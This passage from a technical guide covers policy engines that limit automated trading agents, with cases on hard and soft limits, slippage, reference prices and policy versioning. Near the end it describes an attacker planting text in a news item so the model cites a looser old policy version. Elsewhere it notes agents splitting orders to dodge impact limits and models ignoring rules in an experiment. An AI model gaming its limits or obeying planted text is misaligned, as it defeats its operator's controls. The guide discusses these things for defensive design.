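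The lists are part of the policy because adding a token permits new trades, just as raising a cap does. If someone could edit the approved list without creating a new version, "version 12" could block a purchase on Monday and allow it on Tuesday. Replaying Monday's decision with Tuesday's list would then give the wrong result. The policy contains the rule that a customer must be verified, but verification status is a fact about one customer, so the engine looks it up and stores it in the decision record.

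Governments update sanctions lists on their own schedule, and a firm cannot wait for its next policy review to apply the changes, so each new list should automatically create a new policy version. Code can compare cryptocurrency addresses exactly, but names are harder to match because one person's name may have several spellings and thousands of people may share it. A program can find the likely matches, but a person then has to decide whether the customer is the one on the list. Ownership further complicates the check because US sanctions also cover companies that are at least half owned by listed people, even if the companies themselves are not listed.

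### Hard and soft limits at Citigroup

A mistaken order at Citigroup's London trading business on May 2, 2022, shows the risk of relying on soft limits, which a person can override. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets, fined the business £27.8 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) describes the order's path in detail.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. This created 349 stock orders worth $444 billion in total. A field on the screen should have shown that total, but a price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued.

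| Limit in the order system | Type | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one stock order | hard | $2 billion |
| Shares in one stock order | hard | 200 million |
| Value of one stock order | soft | $50 million |
| Size of one stock order against average daily trading | soft | 30% |
| Value of the whole basket | soft | $100 million |
| Value of the whole basket | hard | none |

A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The whole basket had triggered its soft limit, but the warning showed only that the system could not find the value because market data were missing. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. The hard limits stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, leaving 291 worth about $196 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final window that correctly showed the remaining total.

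Later checks suspended many of the orders. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes after sending them, but by then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the mistake cost it $48 million.

According to the FCA, a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. A cap on each order is not enough. In London, 291 orders were each small enough to pass the hard limits, but their total was enormous. Version 12's daily spending cap limits the example agent's total in the same way that a basket limit would.

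Citigroup then added the $4 billion limit in London and cut the hard limit on a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million. The $4 billion limit is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If a trader typed one extra zero, making the order $580 million, only a soft limit on the whole basket would catch it. A firm therefore needs a hard limit above any order it could legitimately place and a soft limit close to the top of its normal range.

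A soft limit works only if somebody reads the warning. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined the business a further £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an earlier incident, in November 2020. Afterwards, a trader said that the same pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors found that year that managers in the share-trading business were not monitoring how traders overrode soft limits.

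When an automated agent's order exceeds a soft limit, the policy engine should send it to a person. If the model could override the warning itself, the limit would be no stronger than a sentence in its instructions. The reviewer should see one request at a time, with the calculated amount and the normal range. If the engine cannot calculate the amount, it should refuse the order outright.

Some software also has a setting that records a breach without blocking the order or warning anyone. One ready-made OpenPit configuration enforces a profit-and-loss limit but only tracks an account's available funds, so they can go negative. The documentation explains this, but an operator who saw only the word "killswitch" in the configuration's name might assume that it also blocked overspending. Submitting an order that exceeds the available funds would show that it doesn't.

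### Choosing the numbers

Merrill Lynch had hard limits on order size, but they were far too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. One limit allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal 63 days of trading. Some other strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which the firm cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. Merrill Lynch paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

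The orders that caused damage were much smaller than these limits. In April 2013, Merrill Lynch used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell more than 99% in under two seconds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. The firm's periodic reviews confirmed that its controls were working as expected but did not consider whether the limits were low enough to be effective.

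A second case shows why a limit on order size should depend on an asset's normal trading volume. In May 2013 a Merrill Lynch trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum less than a minute before the market closed, then added another 150,000. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent. Markets Media's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* puts the first order at about 12% of the stock's average daily volume. That order was worth about $36 million, far below the $250 million limit that applied to many of the firm's orders, but a limit of 10% of daily volume would have stopped it. A price limit would also help, because even a fairly small order can do damage if it executes too quickly.

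An operator can base a concentration cap on the loss it is willing to accept. If the price of ether halved, the example portfolio would lose 10% of its value, or $200,000, on a 20% position, so an operator that could not accept that loss would need a lower cap. This calculation assumes that the other assets hold their value, but digital tokens often fall together. Raven-Agent separately caps the total it can put into related contracts, and a token portfolio could do the same for each group of related tokens.

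The spending cap should depend on how quickly someone would notice a problem. With a cap of $200,000 a day, a malfunctioning agent could spend the equivalent of the whole portfolio in ten days. If a person reviewed the trades only once a week, the agent could spend up to $1.4 million between reviews.

The order cap can be based on normal orders and likely mistakes. If the agent's orders are usually about $20,000, an extra zero turns one into a $200,000 order, which the $50,000 cap blocks. The cap would miss an extra zero on a $4,000 order, since $40,000 is under the cap, but a soft limit that compares each order with recent orders of the same kind might catch it.

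Once the agent is running, its decision records can show which thresholds are wrong. A hard limit that has never refused an order may still be well chosen, since normal orders should not reach it. The operator can test the limit by submitting deliberate mistakes, such as extra zeros, swapped units and repeated orders, to a test copy of the system. The limit is too high if it allows a hundredfold error.

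Constant refusals may mean that a limit is too low or that the agent is ignoring the rules, as some models did in the *ReguSim* experiment. The operator should therefore read a sample of refused proposals before changing the limit. If people override a soft limit almost every time, either the limit is too low or they have stopped reading the warnings.

Limits also go out of date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far from the price at which the order was placed. In March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again until after the mistaken order in 2022. Citigroup required the owners of some limits to justify their values each year, but the PRA found that the inventory for that review left out the order system's price and volume controls. Reed Smith, a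 law firm, lists unclear ownership of trade controls among the weaknesses the FCA found in a 2025 review of several trading firms. Every number in a policy should therefore have a named owner, a written reason and a review date.

### Rules that should go to a person

Many rules for agents are easy to code. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, analysed 126 requirements for customer-service agents, in-car assistants and medical-records assistants. They judged that code could enforce 74% of them, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. None of the three sets came from an investment firm, and a language model wrote the medical rules, so the share that code could enforce in finance could be quite different.

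The requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, one rule barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a version that code can check, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This version is precise but changes the rule, because a customer who writes "I want my money back" has asked for compensation and would not get it.

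*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) distinguishes between conditions that a program can check using data and conditions that depend on meaning, such as whether a message contains personal information. Any automatic judge of the second kind will make some mistakes. A single financial rule can contain both kinds. One guideline in *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of trading agents, lets an agent hold more than 15% of its portfolio in cash only if it identifies a "systemic market downturn". Code can calculate the cash share exactly, but deciding whether a downturn is systemic takes judgement, and an agent that makes this decision itself can excuse itself from the limit.

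A language model can draft code from a written rule. *Agentic Trading* warns that this brings variation into a layer that should give consistent results. The risk is smaller if the model drafts the code once, a person checks it against the original rule, and the operator locks the approved code into a policy version.

When no exact rule fully captures a written policy, code can still decide the clear cases. For example, a payments agent's manual might forbid payments with a suspicious purpose. Code could allow a regular payment of the usual amount to a verified supplier and refuse any payment to a sanctioned account. A first payment to a new supplier, or an invoice for three times the usual amount, would go to a person for review, along with the invoice and the payment history. If that person did not answer in time, the payment would not go ahead.

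## Setting slippage limits

Caps on order size, daily spending and concentration limit how much money an agent can put into a trade, but not what it gets in return. A 20,000 USDC order can be within every cap and still lose nearly all its value at a bad enough price. Version 12 limits this loss with two price rules. The output can be at most 0.5% below the quote, and the average price can be at most 1.5% above a reference price.

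Slippage limits and price impact limits are separate rules, though people often call any bad price "slippage". Slippage is measured from the quote, while price impact comes from the order's own size. As KyberSwap's *Price Impact* explains, each token bought leaves fewer available, so the next one costs more. An exchange's quote normally includes the expected price impact, so a limit measured from the quote can't detect it, however large it is.

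### Price impact in a constant-product pool

Many tokens trade in pools. A pool is a program on a blockchain that holds two tokens and lets anyone swap one for the other. In a constant-product pool, the two balances multiplied together give the same number before and after every trade, ignoring fees. Suppose the pool holds *E* ether and *U* USDC. A buyer who puts in *a* USDC takes out *q* ether, where:

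(*E* − *q*) × (*U* + *a*) = *E* × *U*

Solving for *q* gives the output, and dividing *a* by *q* gives the average price:

*q* = *E* × *a* ÷ (*U* + *a*)

average price = (*U* + *a*) ÷ *E*

The starting price, the price for a tiny purchase, is *U* ÷ *E*. The average price is higher by the fraction *a* ÷ *U*, so a buyer who spends 1% of the pool's USDC balance pays an average price 1% above the starting price.

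Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and 2,000,000 USDC. Ether starts at 2,000 USDC, not the $2,500 of the earlier example, and an independent source also gives a reference price of 2,000 USDC. The table compares a small purchase with one that the $50,000 order cap would normally block.

| | Small purchase | Large purchase |
|---|---|---|
| USDC spent | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Ether quoted | 9.90 | 500 |
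| Average price at the quote | 2,020 | 4,000 |
| Minimum output, 0.5% below the quote | 9.85 | 497.5 |
| Average price at that minimum | 2,030.15 | 4,020 |
| Excess over the reference price at that minimum | 1.51% | 101% |

The large purchase costs twice the starting price, but it passes the rule about the quote because the pool quotes 500 ether and delivers 500, which means there is no slippage. The problem is visible only when the purchase price is compared with the reference price.

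The small purchase narrowly fails too. Its quote is 1% above the reference price, but the minimum output lets the price get another 0.5% worse, which takes it just over the 1.5% limit. The engine must test the worst price the order permits, so it refuses. The agent can fix the proposal by raising the minimum slightly. The lowest minimum that satisfies both rules is:

minimum output = the larger of 0.995 × quote and *a* ÷ (1.015 × reference price)

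For the small purchase this is 9.8522 ether instead of 9.8515. For the large one it is 985.2 ether, almost twice what the pool would pay out, so the trade can't go ahead.

The 0.5% quote rule is still useful when the quote is good. If an exchange offers ether at 2,000, the reference rule alone would let the trade settle at up to 2,030, but the quote rule limits the price to about 2,010.

Some software measures price impact against the pool's own current price. Cosmos' *Understanding Quote Quality Metrics*, a guide for developers, treats this as a separate measure from slippage and from the estimated dollar value of each side of the trade. An agent could get around a limit on price impact by splitting its order. If it spent the 2,000,000 USDC in 100 orders of 20,000, each order's average price would be at most 1% above the pool's price just before it. If nobody else traded in between, the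 agent would still buy 500 ether at an average price of 4,000. A limit measured against a reference price of 2,000 would stop the second order, whose average price is 2,060.

Splitting an order can be sensible if the agent waits between the parts. Other traders will usually sell ether into a pool that pays more than the market price, which brings the pool's price back down.

### Minimum outputs, limit prices and expiry

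The price can move after the policy engine checks a trade, so the transaction that the enforcement point signs must include the minimum output. If the output would be below that minimum when the transaction runs, the exchange's program cancels, or "reverts", the whole swap. The agent then keeps its USDC, but the sender usually still pays the network's fee.

The enforcement point should read the minimum from the transaction itself. Otherwise, a proposal could list a minimum of 9.8522 ether while the minimum in the transaction is zero.

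On a conventional exchange, a limit price serves the same purpose as a minimum output. An order to buy ether at 2,030 or less takes the cheapest offers first and stops when the next one costs more than 2,030. The limit price is slightly stricter because it applies to every unit, not just to the average. In the small purchase above, the average price is 2,020, but the last fraction of an ether costs about 2,040. A limit order may also fill only partly, unless it is "fill-or-kill", which means all at once or not at all. The policy should refuse market orders because they have no limit price.

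A quote also needs an expiry time. Suppose the small purchase is delayed for an hour and ether falls 10%. The same 20,000 USDC should now buy about 11.0 ether, but the order's minimum is still 9.8522, so the tolerance has grown from 0.5% to about 10%. If the transaction includes a deadline, the exchange's program rejects it after that time.

Expiry also makes retries safer. An agent that gets no answer may assume its order failed and send another, and then both may execute. The first order can't execute after it expires, so the agent can then check its balance and try again. The retry uses a new quote, which needs a new proposal and a new check.

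### How others exploit a loose tolerance

Transactions on a public blockchain often wait in a queue, the mempool, before they execute. Anyone can read them there and pay to have another transaction executed first. In a sandwich attack, someone buys just before a large purchase and sells right after it.

Suppose the agent spends 20,000 USDC in the example pool with a 5% tolerance, so it accepts as little as 9.41 ether. An attacker first spends about 52,200 USDC on ether, which raises the price just enough for the agent to receive exactly its minimum. After the agent's trade, the attacker sells the ether for about 53,200 USDC and makes about $1,000 at the agent's expense. With a tolerance of 0.5%, an attacker could make at most about $100. Fees reduce both profits and may make the smaller one not worth pursuing.

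Traders can also submit transactions through private channels that bypass the public queue. This helps, but these channels can leak transactions, so the minimum output still matters.

### The cost of tight limits

A tight slippage limit makes a trade more likely to fail, so exchanges often choose tolerances that favour completion. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital tokens, offers an automatic setting that looks for the lowest tolerance at which the trade will still succeed.

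A failed trade, like a refusal when data are missing, costs most when the agent is selling in a falling market. Suppose the agent wants to sell $50,000 of ether while the price falls 1% between each quote and its settlement. With a 0.5% tolerance, every attempt fails, and after five attempts the ether is worth about $2,450 less. A 2% tolerance would have let the first attempt succeed at a cost of about $500.

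The policy should set a separate, wider tolerance for sales and a maximum number of attempts, after which the sale goes to a person. The operator should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers, since waiting may cost more than selling at a poor price. If the agent could instead widen the tolerance after each failure without a ceiling, it would eventually accept any price, and an attacker would have a reason to make its trades fail.

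Testing a trade before sending it can avoid some failures. A proposal on Goverland for managing the treasury of Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, describes a tool that estimates whether a swap will succeed with given settings. The proposal suggests trying a larger slippage tolerance if the test fails. An agent could do the same as long as the policy sets the maximum tolerance.

### The swap of 12 March 2026

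On 12 March 2026, a trader using Aave's website on a phone swapped 50,432,688 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, for Aave's own token, AAVE. The trader received about 327 AAVE, worth roughly $36,000. FinTech Weekly's *DeFi Slippage, Aave Swap Gone Wrong* reports a price of about $154,000 per token, when the market price was around $114.

CoW Swap, a trading service built into the website, arranged the swap. It holds auctions in which independent firms called solvers compete to find the best route for an order. The winning route first exchanged the USDT for 17,957 ether. Antoine (2026), in *How Three Infrastructure Failures Turned a $50M Collateral Swap into $36K*, values that ether at about $37 million, so the first exchange lost roughly a quarter of the money.

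The route then put all the ether into a pool on another exchange, SushiSwap. Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* (2026), an anonymous analysis, reports that the pool held 331.63 AAVE and 17.65 ether. The order was more than 1,000 times the pool's ether balance. The constant-product formula gives an output of 331.3 AAVE, which is almost all the AAVE in the pool and close to what the trader received.

The slippage limit worked as designed. Grabina (2026), an engineer at Aave, wrote that the order used the suggested tolerance of 1.21% and that the trader received a 0.7% surplus. According to Rekt, the signed minimum was 324.94 AAVE and the trader received 327.24 AAVE.

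Grabina put the original quote at under 140 AAVE, while CoW Swap put it at about 329. CoW Swap's figure fits the order better, because 1.21% below 329 is almost exactly the signed minimum. The quote was terrible by either figure, so a minimum calculated from it would be terrible too.

The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) compares Aave's and CoW Swap's accounts of the incident. Aave blamed a market with too few tokens for sale. It also said that the website had displayed "High price impact (99.9%)" and that the trader had ticked a box accepting a possible loss of 100%.

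CoW Swap described a series of technical failures. The best initial quotes would have returned $5–6 million worth of AAVE, but old code in its software rejected them because they needed more than 12 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. Later, a solver with a better route won two auctions but never submitted either transaction. It then stopped bidding, so a much worse route won.

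The old ceiling probably mattered less than it first appears, because the best route would have failed anyway. Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster* (2026) reports that this route needed about 20 million units of gas, more than Ethereum allows in one transaction. In the reported accounts, neither company explains why the winning solver never submitted its transactions.

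A research digest from Flashbots, which studies how Ethereum transactions are ordered, lists a third account, in which Aave's screen showed a much better quote than the price in the order Aave sent to CoW Swap. Aave's record of the 99.9% warning is evidence against this account, though a screen could show both the better quote and the warning.

A reference-price check would have stopped the trade whichever account is right, because even the best quotes meant losing about 90%. At a market price of $114, version 12's rule would have required at least 436,000 AAVE for this much money, but the order accepted 325.

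According to Rekt's account of the order of transactions, a bot profited from the bad price but did not cause it. Nobody had touched the SushiSwap pool before the trader's transaction. Immediately afterwards, the bot sold AAVE into the pool at the inflated price, took out 17,929 ether, and paid most of its value to the firm that assembled the block of transactions. Some reports, including FinTech Weekly's, say that a sandwich attack took the money, but they are less specific about the order of transactions.

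### Aave's 25% block

Aave responded by announcing Aave Shield, which blocks any swap with a price impact above 25%. According to Toti (2026), in *Why is AAVE rising after a $50M crypto swap disaster?*, the block is on by default and users can turn it off only in the Settings menu.

Aave's website may have had a similar limit before. Rekt quotes Marc Zeller, who led a group that worked on Aave, as saying that the previous version had a hard limit of about 30%. Aave Labs, which develops the website, replaced that version in December 2025. Zeller was in a dispute with Aave Labs at the time, but Rekt also reports that LlamaSwap, a free trading tool, blocked the same trade.

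It is unclear whether Aave Shield went live. The Block wrote that Aave was deploying it, while Antoine and ForkLog (2026) described it as already deployed or launched. Aave Labs' *AL Development Update* (2026) for April lists work on the website and on CoW Swap but does not mention Shield, and neither does Aave Labs' May report. This is weak evidence that Shield did not launch, because a feature launched in March might not appear in later reports. Anyone who relies on Shield can test it by requesting a deliberately bad swap on the live website, without signing anything, and seeing whether the site refuses.

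Even if it works, a 25% limit prevents only very large losses. Aave's 99.9% warning implies that Aave measures impact as the share of value lost. By that measure, a buyer in the example pool could spend about $667,000 and lose $167,000 without triggering the block. On a $50 million swap, the limit would allow a loss of more than $12 million.

A lower limit would also stop more legitimate trades. BlockEden.xyz (2026) points out that even 25% would block many of them in tokens with few buyers and sellers. CoW Swap argued after the incident that blocking trades takes away choices that matter when the market crashes or a token loses its peg to the dollar. This is a reasonable argument for a public website, whose users have different aims. But the operator of a single agent knows its purpose, so they can set a much lower limit.

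### What carries over to agents

The trader was a person, and nobody has established why they accepted the warning. By mid-March the trader had not contacted either company. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would accept such a quote, but an agent could make the same mistake.

An agent might receive the warning as a number in a tool's output and confirm the trade by setting a field such as `accept_high_impact` to true. The enforcement point should therefore keep that field set to false. A switch in a Settings menu is no safer, because an agent that operates a web browser can open the menu. Aave Shield makes it harder for a person to confirm by accident, but the agent's operator still needs a limit in the policy.

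Live Bitcoin News reports that Aave and CoW Swap were also discussing mandatory cooling-off periods. A delay gives a person time to reconsider, but a model that reads the same quote ten minutes later may well make the same choice. Delaying an agent's trade is therefore useful mainly if a person reviews it in the meantime.

The user should see the result of a trade in money. DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* (2026) argues that showing a percentage doesn't have the same effect as telling the user they will receive about $35,000 for $50,000,000. The policy engine can calculate this amount from the minimum output and the reference price.

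### Choosing the reference price

A wrong reference price can cause the slippage check to allow bad trades or refuse fair ones. If the reference price is still 2,000 after the market has fallen to 1,900, Version 12 would allow a purchase at 2,030, almost 7% above the market. If the market had instead risen to 2,100, the engine would refuse every fair quote.

A maximum age helps, but a recent timestamp does not guarantee an accurate price. Some blockchain price feeds publish a new price only when the price has moved by a set amount, such as 0.5%, or when a set time has passed. Such a feed can be 0.5% off while working normally, which uses up a third of version 12's 1.5% margin. The operator should find out how a feed updates before choosing the maximum age or the margin.

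The reference price must not come from the pool that supplies the quote. In the example pool, an attacker could double the price of ether to 4,000 by spending about 828,000 USDC. A quote near 4,000 would then pass a check against that pool's price. The attacker could sell the ether back afterwards and recover most or all of the money.

Averaging prices over time makes manipulating the price more expensive, because the attacker has to keep it high while other traders sell. The average also lags behind real changes. If ether falls steadily by 6% over half an hour, the half-hour average is about 3% above the current price at the end.

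Taking prices from several exchanges may not help with a thinly traded token. In October 2022 a trader drove up the price of MNGO, the token of the trading platform Mango Markets, on the exchanges that supplied the platform's prices. The trader then borrowed more than $100 million against holdings valued at the inflated price. An operator who can't find a reference price that would be expensive to manipulate should leave the token off the approved list.

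Mismatched units can cause errors too. A dollar price for ether matches a price in USDC only while USDC is worth a dollar. In March 2023, USDC briefly fell below 90 cents. At 88 cents, ether worth $2,000 costs about 2,273 USDC, and an engine that treated the two units as equal would reject a fair trade. The engine should convert both sides of the trade to dollars using a separate price for USDC.

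With three independent price sources, the engine can use the median. If the prices are 2,000, 2,004 and 4,000, the median is 2,004, whereas the average is 2,668. With two sources, it can use the lower price for purchases and the higher one for sales, so that an error in one source can't loosen the limit. If the sources differ by more than a set amount, such as 1%, the engine should treat the price as missing.

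Even an established price feed can fail. Two days before the swap, a wrong setting distorted one of Aave's own price feeds and caused about $26 million of unjustified forced sales, according to The Block. The policy version should specify which price sources to use, how to handle disagreements between them, and how old prices can be. The engine should store every price it received in the decision record, including those it did not use.

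## Identifying policy versions and recording them in each proposal

The name "version 12" is useful only if it always refers to the same rules. Suppose an investigator asks next year why the agent was able to spend 20,000 USDC on ether. The answer depends on the caps, the approved list, the price sources and the agent's balances when it made the trade, most of which will have changed since. The operator can answer only by retrieving the exact policy the engine applied and the exact facts it used.

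### What a version has to cover

A policy version should include everything that can change a verdict except the proposal and facts such as balances and prices. For version 12, that means the rules, the caps and tolerances, the maximum age of each fact, the choice of price sources, the approved lists, and the table that maps the name "ether" to an identifier.

A version also has to specify the build of the policy engine, because an upgrade could loosen a rule that nobody has edited. For example, the rounding mistake that lets a 20.5% position pass a 20% cap happens in Python 3 but not in Python 2, which rounds 20.5 up to 21.

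Rules that rely on estimates need more than a fixed policy version. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which replays agents' proposals under many limits, also fixes the version of the risk estimator and its random seeds. A firm that caps its value at risk would have to do the same.

### Hashes and version numbers

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a way to create two files with the same hash. If the operator stores version 12's hash, anyone can later check whether a file is version 12.

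A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, so two files with the same meaning can have different hashes. For example, one program might write the order cap before the daily cap and another might write it after. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a standard way to write JSON, a common text format, to prevent this. The method sorts the field names, removes spaces between items and writes each number in one form, so 4.50 becomes 4.5.

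The standard keeps list items in their original order, so a program should sort the approved list before hashing it. The standard also stores numbers in a format that is exact for whole numbers only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵, which is about 0.009 ether in ether's smallest unit. A minimum output of 7.9202 ether should therefore be stored as a text string, "7920200000000000000".

A mismatch in field order once caused a failure in Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine that loads its rules and data as a "bundle". According to ManKier's *opa-sign* manual page, a signed bundle lists a SHA-256 hash for each rule file, each data file and the manifest, a file that describes the bundle. In *Mutated manifest file prevents bundle loading*, CristianJena (January 2022) reported that the engine rejected bundles it had just signed. The engine sorted the manifest's fields before checking the hash but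 not before creating it.

The failure was safe because the engine refused to load the bundle. The user's workaround was riskier because it excluded the manifest, which contained the version label, from the check. The developers fixed the bug within days by sorting the fields both times.

A hash doesn't show which of two versions is newer, and it is hard to remember or say aloud. A version number solves both problems, but someone could give two different policies the same number by mistake. Open Policy Agent's *management bundles* gives an example in which the version label is a Git commit hash, which identifies one saved state of a code repository. That works if the approved list is in the repository, but not if the engine loads it from a separate database. It is safest to record the version number and the hash together.

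Version numbers should only increase, even when the operator restores old rules. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends republishing the old content under a new number. If version 13 is faulty, the operator copies version 12's rules into version 14. Reissuing version 12 would require engines to accept older versions, which could restore permissions that the operator had cancelled.

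A digital signature adds evidence of who issued the policy. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026) describes a design in which each update carries a number, a hash and the issuer's signature. The system accepts an update only if the hash matches, the signature is valid, the issuer has authority to publish policies, and the number is higher than the current one.

### Selecting the version in force

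A policy store may contain drafts, expired versions and approved versions that have not yet started. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, give an algorithm for choosing among them:

1. Find the policies for this type of work and this jurisdiction.
2. Keep only the approved ones.
3. Keep only those whose effective period includes the current time.
4. If none remain, stop and send the case to a person.
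5. Choose the highest version number.
6. Recompute the hash, and stop if it doesn't match.
7. Record which version the system selected.

The algorithm comes from their work on agents that verify the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. Before the agents, staff and simple rules handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day.

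The most serious failure in this deployment involved an outdated policy. The compliance team decided that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an extra identity check. An automated feed delivered the new policy, but it could not take effect until a reviewer approved it. In the meantime, the agents kept applying the old policy and requiring the check. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's monitoring had missed.

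The algorithm above would not have prevented this. The old policy was still approved and, unless someone had entered an end date, still in its effective period. The new one lacked approval, so the algorithm would have discarded it in step 2.

Guda and colleagues propose treating an unapproved successor as a sign that the current policy may be out of date. The system would then send the affected cases to a person until the reviewer decides. This keeps the sign-off step, but if every proposal counted as affected, anyone who could submit a draft could stop automated trading.

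As a narrower fix, the engine could run both versions and send a proposal to a person only if their results differ. In the credit example, that would affect only applicants above the score threshold. If the draft failed to run, the engine would treat the failure as a difference.

Setting a start date for a planned change can avoid the gap. If the reviewer approves version 13 on Friday and it takes effect on Monday, every engine can load it in advance and switch at the same time. An urgent tightening can't wait, so it needs a faster approval process.

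### Servers with different versions at Knight Capital

The right policy version must also reach every server that applies it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a US broker lost more than $460 million after it failed to install new order-routing software on one of its servers. A policy engine that runs on several servers can fail in the same way.

In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so an order with that flag would run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

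Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the original order. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg, so on August 1 the eighth server kept sending orders after the original ones were filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

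Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Restoring an old version is safe only if the rest of the system still works with it.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have found the missed server. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

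A program can do this second check for a policy engine. Each server reports the number and hash of the version it is running, and the enforcement point rejects verdicts from any server that differs. Checking for a majority is not enough, since seven of Knight's eight servers had the right code. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* activates a new policy once more than half of its nodes report the same version and hash. This is safe only if a node still running an older version can't approve anything on its own.

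An agent that retries refused orders makes an outdated server more dangerous. Suppose one of eight servers still has an older, looser version of the policy, and each request goes to a random server. An agent that submits the same order five times has a 49% chance (1 − (7/8)⁵) of reaching the outdated server at least once.

### The proposal and its decision record

The table shows the proposal for the example trade, followed by what the decision record adds. "Trusted code" means ordinary code that the model can't alter.

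| Field | Example trade | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal** | | |
| Action and asset | buy ether | model |
| Amount to spend | 20,000 USDC | model |
| Minimum output | 7.9202 ether | model, copying a figure calculated by code |
| Policy version the model read | 12 | model |
| Explanation | free text | model |
| Proposal ID and time received | unique ID, time | trusted code |
| **Added by the decision record** | | |
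| Asset identifier | ether's entry in the fixed table | trusted code |
| Holdings | $300,000 of ether in a $2,000,000 portfolio | trusted code |
| Spending in the past 24 hours | $0 | trusted code |
| Quote | 7.96 ether | trusted code |
| Reference price | $2,500, with its source and time | trusted code |
| Policy version applied | 12, with its hash | trusted code |
| Engine build | exact release | trusted code |
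| Verdict | allow | trusted code |
| Reasons | result of each rule, such as $20,000 against a $50,000 cap | trusted code |
| Decision time and previous record's hash | time, hash | trusted code |

Code calculates the minimum output because models often get such sums wrong, as Barbieri and colleagues found with broker fees. The explanation may help an investigator, but the engine should ignore it.

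The proposal ID distinguishes a second order from an accidental repeat of the first. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an authorisation system that recognises duplicates by hashing the content of each request. In a test with 1,000,000 copies of one request, it never carried out the action twice. But an agent may have a good reason to buy 20,000 USDC of ether twice in one day, and the two orders could have identical content. Trusted code should therefore give each new proposal its own ID and keep that ID when it resends the proposal after a lost connection.

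Fatmi's decision record is much shorter than the one above. It contains a sequence number, the policy version, the verdict, the time, and hashes of the action, the system's state and the previous record. A balance can't be recovered from its hash, so the operator can replay a decision only if they also keep the original data.

Most systems of this kind have the engine look up the facts. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes letting the agent collect them in a form it can't alter. The agent first declares its intended action and receives a random identifier for it. It then asks independent sources for the required facts, and each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. A central service checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that nothing is missing, and applies a fixed policy to the facts.

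In a software example, the agent can release a new program only with signed evidence that the tests passed, two people approved the code, and a scan found no serious security flaws. The agent can't reuse evidence from an earlier release because the identifier would not match. Anyone with the recorded evidence and the policy can recheck the decision later.

A signature proves where a fact came from, but the source may still be wrong. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that a fact can change before it expires, and that collecting several signatures may be too slow for routine actions. A trading agent that could request several signed prices within a minute could submit the one most favourable to its order, so it is safer for the engine to retrieve the price itself.

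### Why the engine must choose the version

The proposal records the version that the model read, but the engine must not use that field to decide which rules to apply. If version 11 had an order cap of $100,000 and the engine applied whichever version the proposal named, the model could get a $60,000 order approved by writing "11" instead of "12". An attacker could also plant text in a news item telling the model to write "11". The old version would have a valid hash and a genuine signature, so neither check would reveal the problem.

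Software updates have a similar weakness. The Update Framework, a security standard for update systems, aims to prevent three attacks. In a rollback attack, an attacker tricks a computer into installing an older version than one it already knows about. In a freeze attack, an attacker keeps sending the same outdated information so that the computer never learns of an update. In a mix-and-match attack, an attacker combines parts that were never released together.

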